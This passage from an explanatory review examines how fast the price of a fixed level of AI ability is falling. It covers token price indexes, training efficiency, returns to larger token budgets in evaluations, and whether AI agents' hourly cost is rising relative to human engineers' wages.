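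A third method, the hedonic index, gives a much slower decline. It estimates how price varies with quality, then uses that relationship to track the price of constant quality over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies this method to the whole market, using 21,024 list prices and 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval 10 to 59 percent), or a factor of about 1.7.

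List prices for individual models fell by only 7 percent a year over the same period. Nearly all of the quality-adjusted decline came when developers released new models at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. A research group that stays with the same model therefore saves little. To get the lower price, it has to switch models and then check that its scaffold still works.

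*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives one of the steeper estimates of the decline, with a given level of ability costing about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Three years to March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
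| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A full run of a test | About 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A question at a given score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | A task at a given level of ability | About 30-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens across the whole market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

Only part of the gap between 1.7 and 13 arises because Zhu measures the whole market and Epoch AI follows only the cheapest option. Even among the cheapest models above a certain level of capability, Zhu found that the price per token fell by just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. An index of token prices also misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same score, which Epoch AI's index includes. Zhu tried to build an index per completed task, but the data did not show whether the price was rising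 or falling. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. The per-task index therefore gives no reason to reject the figure of 13.

For a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, the price of answering short questions at a fixed level of ability seems to be falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

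### What makes the price fall

Better training, which gets the same ability into a smaller model, could lower the price of a given score. So could cheaper chips, more efficient use of those chips, and lower profit margins.

Gundlach and colleagues separate some of these by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If prices across the market fall faster than prices for open models, shrinking margins are a likely reason. Chip prices are public, and the cost of a given amount of computation falls by about 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by both factors leaves a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Their figures give this breakdown:

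| | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall per year | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Margins (all models ÷ open models) | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. The remainder is about threefold for both tests, and the faster fall in mathematics comes from the estimate for margins. That estimate is indirect, and open models may differ from closed ones in more than their pricing. The intervals around both rates are also wide. The threefold remainder depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a given science score, after allowing for cheaper chips, did not fall.

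The rest comes from better training and more efficient serving, which price data cannot separate. One serving technique is speculative decoding, where a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This can double the large model's speed at no extra cost, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

The allowance for chips may be too small for agents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The price of raw computation does not reflect that improvement.

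Some of the saving comes from developers spending more on training to make each later use cheaper. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, an earlier study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), estimates that a developer can cut the computation per use tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training. That is worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but the price of a fixed level of ability includes the extra training cost only if the developer passes it on.

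### Algorithmic efficiency in training

Progress in training can be measured in computation instead of price. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests that overlap enough to link them. They then assume that capability depends on training computation as follows:

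capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of different-sized models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation share the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year developers could reach the same capability with about six times less computation (e^(0.297/0.168)).

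The estimate is very uncertain because k is uncertain. One Llama generation gives a rate of fourfold a year and another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes. It finds that developers who keep scaling up have gained enormously from new algorithms, while small developers have gained at a rate much closer to that of hardware progress. If so, slower growth in computing power would also slow efficiency gains.

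A sixfold saving in training computation would make a model about 2.4 times cheaper to run. As a rule of thumb, the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, which grows with the square root of the computation used to train it. Smaller models would therefore account for a factor of about 2.4 in the remainder of roughly three that Gundlach and colleagues found, leaving a factor of about 1.3 for better serving, distillation and longer training. This split is only a rough guide because the range around the sixfold estimate is so wide.

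### Whether research agents become cheaper at the same rate

Applying these rates to research agents is risky because doing research differs from answering exam questions. Epoch AI's index prices whole answers, so it accounts for changes in how many tokens a model uses. But its five tests consist of self-contained problems in mathematics, science and games. None of them requires an agent to run experiments for days, keep track of the results and decide when to abandon an idea.

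Small differences in reliability matter more in long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete the project in about 90 percent of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete it in only about 37 percent. A short exam might hardly distinguish the two. The difference may be smaller in practice because real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a cheap model that matches an expensive one on GPQA Diamond may still be a poor substitute on a long project.

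SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, is the closest of these tests to research work, but it has the weakest data. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it, and they used current prices for cached tokens because they had no historical ones. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token and leaves out caching discounts, whereas the 100-step run described earlier used 109 input tokens for every output token, and nearly all of the input tokens were cached. A deeper discount on cached tokens could make agents much cheaper to run without affecting Zhu's index.

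A small model can also score well without having the ability a test is meant to measure if the questions, or others very like them, appear in its training data. Zhu was able to check nine of the ten tests that anchor the quality scale for signs of this. On six of them, newer and older models of the same overall capability got different results. Leaked questions could explain this, though other explanations are possible. Removing those six tests barely changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods it slowed the estimated price decline, from 53 to 30 percent a year with one and from 59 to 32 percent with the other. The main estimate, which uses the third method, fell by less, and that change could be due to chance.

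Even if tokens for research became 13 times cheaper each year, the total cost would fall more slowly. An average attempt in the *ReproBAIT* study cost $10.32 in tokens and $10.74 in GPU rental. If the tokens became 13 times cheaper and the same GPU computation became 30 percent cheaper, the total would fall from $21.06 to $8.31, or 2.5-fold. If the attempt also took an hour of a person's time at $100, the total would fall by only about 11 percent.

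Nobody has yet built a fixed-ability price index for complete research projects. It would need a standard that agents can meet and that judges apply the same way every year. Open-ended questions like those in the shadow evaluations don't have a starting price, because no agent produced an acceptable paper.

### The list prices of the best models

Laboratories often want the best model available, and its price need not fall. These are the launch prices of some leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, per million tokens:

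| Launch | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic's top price fell by two thirds in November 2025, then doubled when it introduced a more expensive class of model above Opus. Anthropic later cut that price from $10 to $8 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), which still left Fable at twice the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Over the whole period, Anthropic's top price fell by 47 percent, about as much as Epoch AI's index falls in one quarter. OpenAI's input price rose eightfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

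Cached tokens became cheaper along with the rest. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists them at $0.20 per million, down from $0.25 for Fable 5.1. With the same number of tokens and the same assumed surcharge for writing to the cache, the 100-step run would cost $8.22 instead of $10.27.

The best models often use more tokens, however, because they reason at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test on the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as prices per token generally fell. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

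The share of progress that depends on higher spending varies by subject. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of the test constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but reduced it by only around 15 to 20 percent in mathematics and software. This is mildly encouraging for research agents, whose work is closer to programming than to answering science questions, though the software figures again come from only 13 data points.

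The price of a fixed level of ability can fall in the same year that the cost of using the best model rises. Suppose a laboratory pays $300 to run 1,000 difficult questions through the best model available. At Epoch AI's average rate, another model will match those answers a year later for about $23, or 92 percent less. But if the laboratory again chooses the best model, and the cost of using it rises at the lowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, the laboratory will pay $900, three times as much as before.

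## What extra spending buys in controlled tests

Giving an agent ten times as many tokens can raise its performance on software tasks by about 25 percent, but beyond a certain budget, more spending barely improves performance. Budget experiments measure what a customer gets for the next dollar by varying the spending while holding the task and the model fixed, whereas price indexes hold a score fixed.

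### Seven tests with larger budgets

The broadest of these experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 models and seven tests. Six of the models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted the five main tests, which cover software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The other two tests use hacking tasks, for which AISI already had results from up to ten models.

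On the main tests, each run could use 5 million to 30 million tokens. When a run's record grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold summarized it. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the rest they received only an acknowledgement. On most tests, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and AISI's cap.

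| Test | Subject | Largest usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

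The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

Most of the benefit in software came in the first few million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports an improvement of about 25 percent from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are smaller because its starting budgets were already large.

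A run's cost can grow more slowly than its token count. At the prices in the earlier 100-step example, with caching, a run of about 1 million tokens costs $1.51 and a run of 11 million costs $8.89. The longer run costs only about six times as much because a larger share of its tokens are reread from the cache at a lower price.

Extra budget no longer helps once the agent stops producing new answers. Without feedback, 92 percent of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 8 percent used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, where agents get more information from each command they try, about a third of runs used up their tokens.

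Extra spending sometimes raised scores far more when agents got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when agents learned whether they were right and 9 points when they didn't. Few researchers have an answer key, so the lower figure is the better guide to open-ended work. Even that figure overstates the gain for a customer, who has to pick one answer, because it counts the best answer in a run. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most tests.

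### Newer and older models

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most later models kept improving as budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six of the seven tests and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six. Newer models also solved tasks more reliably on five tests, but used fewer output tokens on only four. There was no clear token saving in mathematics or expert knowledge, so a newer model won't necessarily need fewer tokens for the same problem.

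Larger token budgets also lengthen measured time horizons. AISI estimated the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 percent. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year looked about 60 percent faster at the higher cap.

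Despite these averages, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. AISI has not yet published the analysis behind that figure, so it isn't clear what kinds of task these are.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared many published scores, grouping models by the half-year of their release, and found diminishing returns to spending in every period. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score, though the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time.

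### Where to stop a run

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, raising the spending cap first lowered the cost per success and then raised it on both organisations' difficult hacking tasks. When the cap is very low, hardly any run succeeds, so each success costs a great deal. A higher cap gives slow but promising runs time to finish, which lowers the cost per success. The cost rises again once the extra money mostly extends runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

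In an invented example, a customer pays for 100 runs at similar tasks. Each run stops as soon as it succeeds, and a run that fails spends the full cap. Successes come on average halfway between one cap and the next, so runs that need between $5 and $10 to succeed cost an average of $7.50.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success | With $50 of checking per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
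| $2 | 2 | $198 | $99.00 | $2,599.00 |
| $5 | 20 | $465 | $23.25 | $273.25 |
| $10 | 50 | $790 | $15.80 | $115.80 |
| $20 | 60 | $1,240 | $20.67 | $104.00 |
| $40 | 62 | $2,020 | $32.58 | $113.23 |

At a cap of $10, the 50 failures cost $500 and the 50 successes cost $290, which gives the lowest cost per success, $15.80. Doubling the cap to $20 buys ten more successes for another $450, or $45 each. The same $450 would buy about 28 successes in new runs capped at $10.

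The best cap changes when people have to check the results. If checking costs $50 per run, a $20 cap gives the lowest cost per success, because the customer pays for the checking however short the run is. Other fixed costs, such as preparing data or setting up a machine, have the same effect.

Several short runs can replace one long run only if the task can be solved within the lower token cap. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, ten runs of 2 million are unlikely to solve it. In AISI's joint study, about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

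This also helps explain why overall success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. Tasks differ widely in how many tokens they need, and each doubling lets agents complete another group of them.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs raised the share of questions solved from 42 to 61 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it only from 67 to 70 percent, and they helped only when the total budget exceeded 20 million tokens. In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it. A customer without an automatic way to check the results would have to work out which of the ten to trust.

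### Why the bill is hard to predict

Choosing a spending cap requires some idea of what a run will cost. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 bug-fixing tasks four times each. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

When a model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. Some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others at the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents reopened and edited the same files more often in the expensive runs.

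That result is compatible with AISI's, because AISI changed the agents' allowance, whereas Bai and colleagues compared runs that happened to cost different amounts. A run often becomes expensive because it is going badly. Agents also struggle to recognise tasks they can't solve. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

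Expert estimates of how long a task would take a person are only a rough guide to what it costs to run. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a person more than an hour, 11 percent used fewer tokens than the average task in the under-15-minute group.

The agents' own forecasts were also poor. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting work. The estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, making the forecast cost about a third as much as doing the task.

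*How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), an article from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives two reasons for the poor forecasts. An agent can't know in advance how much text it will accumulate, and its path through a task is partly random. Rereading magnifies small errors. In the 100-step example, an agent that expected to need 50 steps would underestimate its input tokens by a factor of almost four. Jiaxin Pei, one of the study's researchers, told Smith that this unpredictability is the main obstacle to charging for results instead of tokens.

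A trial run predicts cost better than a forecast made without one. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a single 11-cent run predicted the cost of a new bug-fixing task under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without any measurement. Trial runs are less useful for a six-day research project, because one could cost as much as the project.

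### Budgets in tests closer to research

Most of AISI's tests and Stanford's bug-fixing tasks have answers that can be checked with a program or an answer key. They resemble parts of a researcher's job, such as writing code and solving a well-defined problem, but they don't require an agent to choose a question or judge whether a finding matters. Experiments that vary an agent's budget on work closer to research are smaller, and their results are mixed.

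In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve another model by changing its training data, training settings and scaffold. The budget paid for services such as training and evaluation. With $500, Claude Opus 5 raised the other model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 18 to 50 percent. They then doubled the budget to $1,000 for four combinations of research agent and test, and results improved in three. The task is close to real research on AI models, but four combinations are too few to show how much another $500 usually buys.

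*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out, removed the main method from each and asked an agent to beat the older methods that remained. Each run had a budget of $10 to $20 and up to 24 hours. The agent, which used GPT-5, stopped making progress after about nine hours. Only one of 15 runs beat the older methods, and it also beat the removed method. If every run used its full budget, the 15 runs cost $150 to $300 in model usage, but one success is a weak basis for estimating the average cost of a success.

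Machine-learning engineering, where agents build and tune models, lies between research and ordinary programming. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent improved steadily as its time limit grew. But in *TML-Bench* (2026), 17 of 40 combinations of model and task got worse at some point as the limit rose from four minutes to 20. Each result there is based on only five runs, so some of the declines could be due to chance.

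Extra time helps only if the agent uses it. On the seven machine-learning research tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used about half its allotted time, much like the agents that left money unspent in the shadow evaluations. Agents may also plan around a deadline. The agent in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* performed differently at the same point in a run depending on how much time it had been promised. The early part of a long run therefore does not reliably show what an agent would do with a small budget.

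Extra spending had a more predictable effect on literature research. The agent in *FS-Researcher* (2026) searches the web in rounds and then writes a report. Increasing the number of rounds from three to ten raised the cost per question from $6.10 to $12.54 and improved the reports, partly because the agent consulted more sources.

### What a high-budget score is worth

Evaluators disagree about how much a score means if an agent reaches it only by spending heavily. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's joelbkr argues that low budgets make agents look less capable than they are. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars on a task that might take a person several hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. A fairer test would let the agent spend until it stops improving or its cost matches the person's.

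Readers often can't tell whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of published results and found that 69 percent did not report a token limit and 93 percent did not report a cost limit. They recommend reporting a curve of scores at different budgets.

One reason for low budgets is that measuring how performance changes with spending is expensive. In one full evaluation, AISI ran each of 107 tasks five times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. AISI had reported an average of $10 per run for an earlier set of tasks with the same cap, and at that rate the full evaluation would cost about $5,350 per model. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, but not to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

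The opposing concern is that paying for enough attempts can raise almost any score. METR (2026) quotes earlier work on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. AlphaCode's accuracy rose to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and to over 30 percent with a million. Doubling the success rate took a thousand times as many attempts, which few customers would pay for.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes two ways an agent's bill may grow. The agent may be doing a longer task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or its bill may be growing as a share of what a person would cost. Only the second makes the agent a worse bargain, and it can't continue indefinitely.

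In AISI's hacking tests, raising one model's cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete 80 percent of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to 4 hours. The cap rose 20-fold and the task length only sixfold, so the token allowance per hour of human work more than tripled. But if such a run costs about $10, it is still cheap compared with four hours of an expert's time.

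Agents may compare less favourably with people on cost as tasks get longer. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, which is around a thousand times as many tokens for a task about 40 times as long. AISI also describes the tokens an agent needs as roughly proportional to the time a person needs, which would instead keep the agent's cost a constant share of the human cost.

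Whether a higher score justifies its cost also depends on what a success is worth. METR suggests putting a value on the score and subtracting the spending. In the simplest case, the value of using an agent on one task is:

net value = value of a success × success rate − spending

The customer calculates this for every possible budget and picks the budget with the highest result. A single published score is enough if the success rate barely changes with spending, but if the rate keeps rising, the customer needs to know it at each budget.

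In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test built from scientific software, Anthropic's Fable solved 67.1 percent of tasks at an estimated $7.90 per attempted task, and OpenAI's Astra solved 63.1 percent at $3.56. Choosing Fable therefore adds four successes per 100 tasks for an extra $434, or about $108 per extra success. If a solved task is worth $50, Astra has the higher net value per attempted task, at $27.99 compared with $25.65 for Fable. At $500 per solved task, Fable's net value is higher, at $327.60 compared with $311.94.

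## The hourly cost of agents against human wages

On software tasks that take people an hour or two, agents have typically cost a few percent of what an engineer would earn, and that share does not seem to be rising. But an essay from December 2025 argued that agents' hourly cost was climbing and that some models already cost as much as people. A 2026 reanalysis disputes this. Both use data from METR, and they disagree mostly because the essay divides a spending limit by the length of a task, while the reanalysis uses what agents actually spent.

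### Ord's reading of METR's chart

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether models' time horizons were growing partly because the models used more computation per task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By Ord's figures, over seven years models had grown 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

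Agents become worse value only if their cost grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If that happens, Ord argues, the record task lengths are like Formula 1, showing what is possible but not what is practical.

The essay therefore looks at hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its time horizon divided by the hours a person would need. If an agent costs $10 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in 20 minutes.

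METR told Ord that its total spending could not answer the question. It lets agents run until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total can be many times what the result required. Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots time horizon against spending, for people and for several models, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If x is the spending, h the horizon and c the hourly cost, then

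c = x / h, so log h = log x − log c

All points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line with this slope that just touches the model's curve. They touch at the model's "sweet spot", the budget at which its hourly cost is lowest. Below the sweet spot, a 10 percent larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10 percent, and above it, by less than 10 percent. Ord also marked a "saturation point", where a 10 percent larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

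These are the rates that Ord read from the chart. The last two columns follow from them.

| | Hourly cost | Share of the engineer's rate | Implied budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer, at best | $120 | 100% | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% | |
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% | |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 11% | |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% | $10 |
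| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% | |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 292% | $525 |

The cost rises steeply near a model's limit. For GPT-5, a time horizon 2.7 times longer takes a budget about 25 times larger. The agent also fails half the time, and Ord notes that a failed attempt can be worse than no attempt.

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from increases in spending that can't continue, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind the trend.

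Ord acknowledged that the essay covers few models, does not plot hourly cost against release date and fits no trend line, and that its 1 percent threshold for saturation is arbitrary. The prices for OpenAI's newer reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an earlier and expensive model, and Ord suspected that the real costs were several times lower. This matters a great deal because the most alarming numbers are for o3 and GPT-5. When a reader asked about relying on METR alone, Ord agreed that this was a big limitation and added that the essay used only a subset of METR's data, which was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

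### What successful runs spent

A 2026 reanalysis on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the cost of each run in METR's records from its token count, then divides that by the human cost METR lists for the task. For each model, it takes the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's time horizon.

The models' horizons grew from minutes to hours, but the cost ratio showed no upward trend. It was roughly 3 percent for current frontier models. Using a narrower or wider band of task lengths gave similar results.

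Long tasks could still have pushed up costs if the successes that extended the horizon were unusually expensive. The reanalysis compares successes on tasks of different lengths and finds that the ratio falls as tasks get longer. Agents fail at most long tasks and probably succeed at the ones that happen to be cheap, so the falling ratio doesn't show that they are more efficient at long tasks.

A further test asks how long a task an agent can complete on a tight budget. The chance of an affordable success is

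P(success within budget) = P(success) × P(cost within budget, given success)

The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task that an agent has at least a 50 percent chance of completing within the budget. Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of two-hour tasks, and 90 percent of those successes stay within the budget. It then completes 54 percent of two-hour tasks within the budget, so its affordable time horizon is at least two hours.

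The reanalysis tests budgets from a quarter of the human cost down to one thirty-second, which would be $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. With or without these limits, the horizon since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. When the standard was an 80 percent chance of success within budget, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The strictest limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones met them for the trend to continue.

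A tight budget shortens the horizon at any given date, but only modestly for Claude Opus 4, the model the reanalysis shows in detail. At these growth rates, a budget limit that halved the horizon would delay a customer by only about three months. Ord expected the delay between what is possible and what is affordable to keep growing, but a constant doubling time implies a constant delay.

### A spending limit is not a bill

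METR gave each model one large token allowance rather than running it separately at every budget. It then calculated the score at each lower limit by counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. The horizontal axis of its chart therefore shows the most an agent may spend on any one task, and many successful runs spend far less.

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its measured horizon reaches that range only with a spending limit above $10 per task. METR's curve covers tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks also move the point where it crosses 50 percent. Above the $10 limit, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from tasks that take people four to 16 hours. The reanalysis describes the result as the price of a four-hour task divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

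Dividing a spending limit of exactly $10 by the horizon gives $6.25 an hour. Actual spending of $1.29 on a task of an hour and a half comes to 86 cents an hour. In the reanalysis, dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much between models can create a false trend in hourly cost or hide a real one.

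Ord defined hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's horizon. The amount agents spent on such tasks is closer to that definition than the limit is.

The reanalysis also repeated the limit-based calculation with its own price estimates, using the budget at which each model reaches 95 percent of its full horizon. This method is close to Ord's, but it gave rates of $5 to $59 an hour, all less than half the engineer's $120. The $350 rate for o3 therefore seems to depend heavily on the price estimates used to calculate it.

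But customers also pay for failed runs, which a median over successful runs leaves out. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take an engineer two hours. It solves 40 for $2 each and 10 for $20 each, and fails at the other 50.

| Measure | Cost | Per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Median successful run | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Spending limit needed for 50 successes | $20.00 | $10.00 |
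| Cost per success if failed runs stop at $2 | $7.60 | $3.80 |
| Cost per success if failed runs spend $20 | $25.60 | $12.80 |
| Cost per success with a limit of $2 | $5.00 | $2.50 |

The limit is a better guide to the customer's cost than the median successful run if failed runs use up their whole allowance, but it overstates the cost if failed runs stop early. The last row shows why the reanalysis concentrates on successes. A customer who sets a low limit keeps 40 of the 50 successes and pays much less for each, but loses the ten hardest tasks, which may be the ones worth paying for.

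In METR's records, most models seem to resemble the cheaper cases. Including failed runs in the reanalysis changes the median cost ratio little for most models but raises it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, early OpenAI reasoning models whose failed runs were also expensive. Ord's concern therefore had some basis for those models.

### How much the 3 percent figure can bear

Counting only successful runs makes agents look cheaper than they are. If half of all runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, a ratio of 3 percent per run becomes 6 percent per success. The median also barely reflects a few very expensive runs, which a customer would still pay for. In the example above, the median success costs $2 but the average success costs $5.60.

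The selection has less effect at the 80 percent time horizon, where a model completes most tasks. The cost ratios there also stay well below 1 and show no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 are noticeably more expensive.

Another weakness of the reanalysis is that it averages the input and output prices, as if each made up half the tokens, because METR's data record only a total for each run. GPT-5's list prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens average about $5.63, so $1.29 corresponds to roughly 230,000 tokens. If all of those had been output, the run would have cost $2.29, and if all had been input, 29 cents. Even $2.29 is about 1 percent of the $180 that an engineer would cost for an hour and a half at Ord's rate.

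The error could be larger if it is unclear whether the totals include text that the model rereads at every step. The earlier 100-step run costs about $2.60 at GPT-5's prices, assuming cached input is a tenth of the fresh price. Averaging the prices gives $1.18 if the total counts only new text and about $62 if it counts every reread token, so the method could understate the cost by about half or overstate it more than twentyfold. METR had recorded the exact cost of a few tasks, and the approximation worked reasonably well for those.

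The prices came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and sometimes differ from what the developer charges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice as much there as directly from Anthropic. Overstating the cost of an older model makes an upward trend harder to see, although a factor of two for one model would not hide a steep trend.

Differences in scaffolds affect the evidence on both sides of the dispute. METR warns that they can make direct comparisons of token use between models misleading. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the agent used more tokens per action because OpenAI's interface lacked an option that METR's scaffold relied on. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, though the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. Scaffold differences could hide a rising cost ratio only if they changed costs severalfold and systematically made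 newer models look cheaper. The reanalysis could not rule this out, because no data set held the scaffold fixed.

Ord's method has an extra source of error because it divides by the time horizon, which is uncertain. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. An hourly cost based on that number could be too high or too low by more than a factor of two. But the errors are highly correlated between models, so they distort the trend in hourly cost less than the estimate for any one model.

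Most of these problems affect the size of the cost ratio more than whether it is rising or falling. The 3 percent figure could plausibly be off by several times, and agents would still have been much cheaper than engineers on METR's tasks. The evidence against a steep upward trend is stronger than Ord's evidence for one, because it covers more and newer models and uses records of individual runs.

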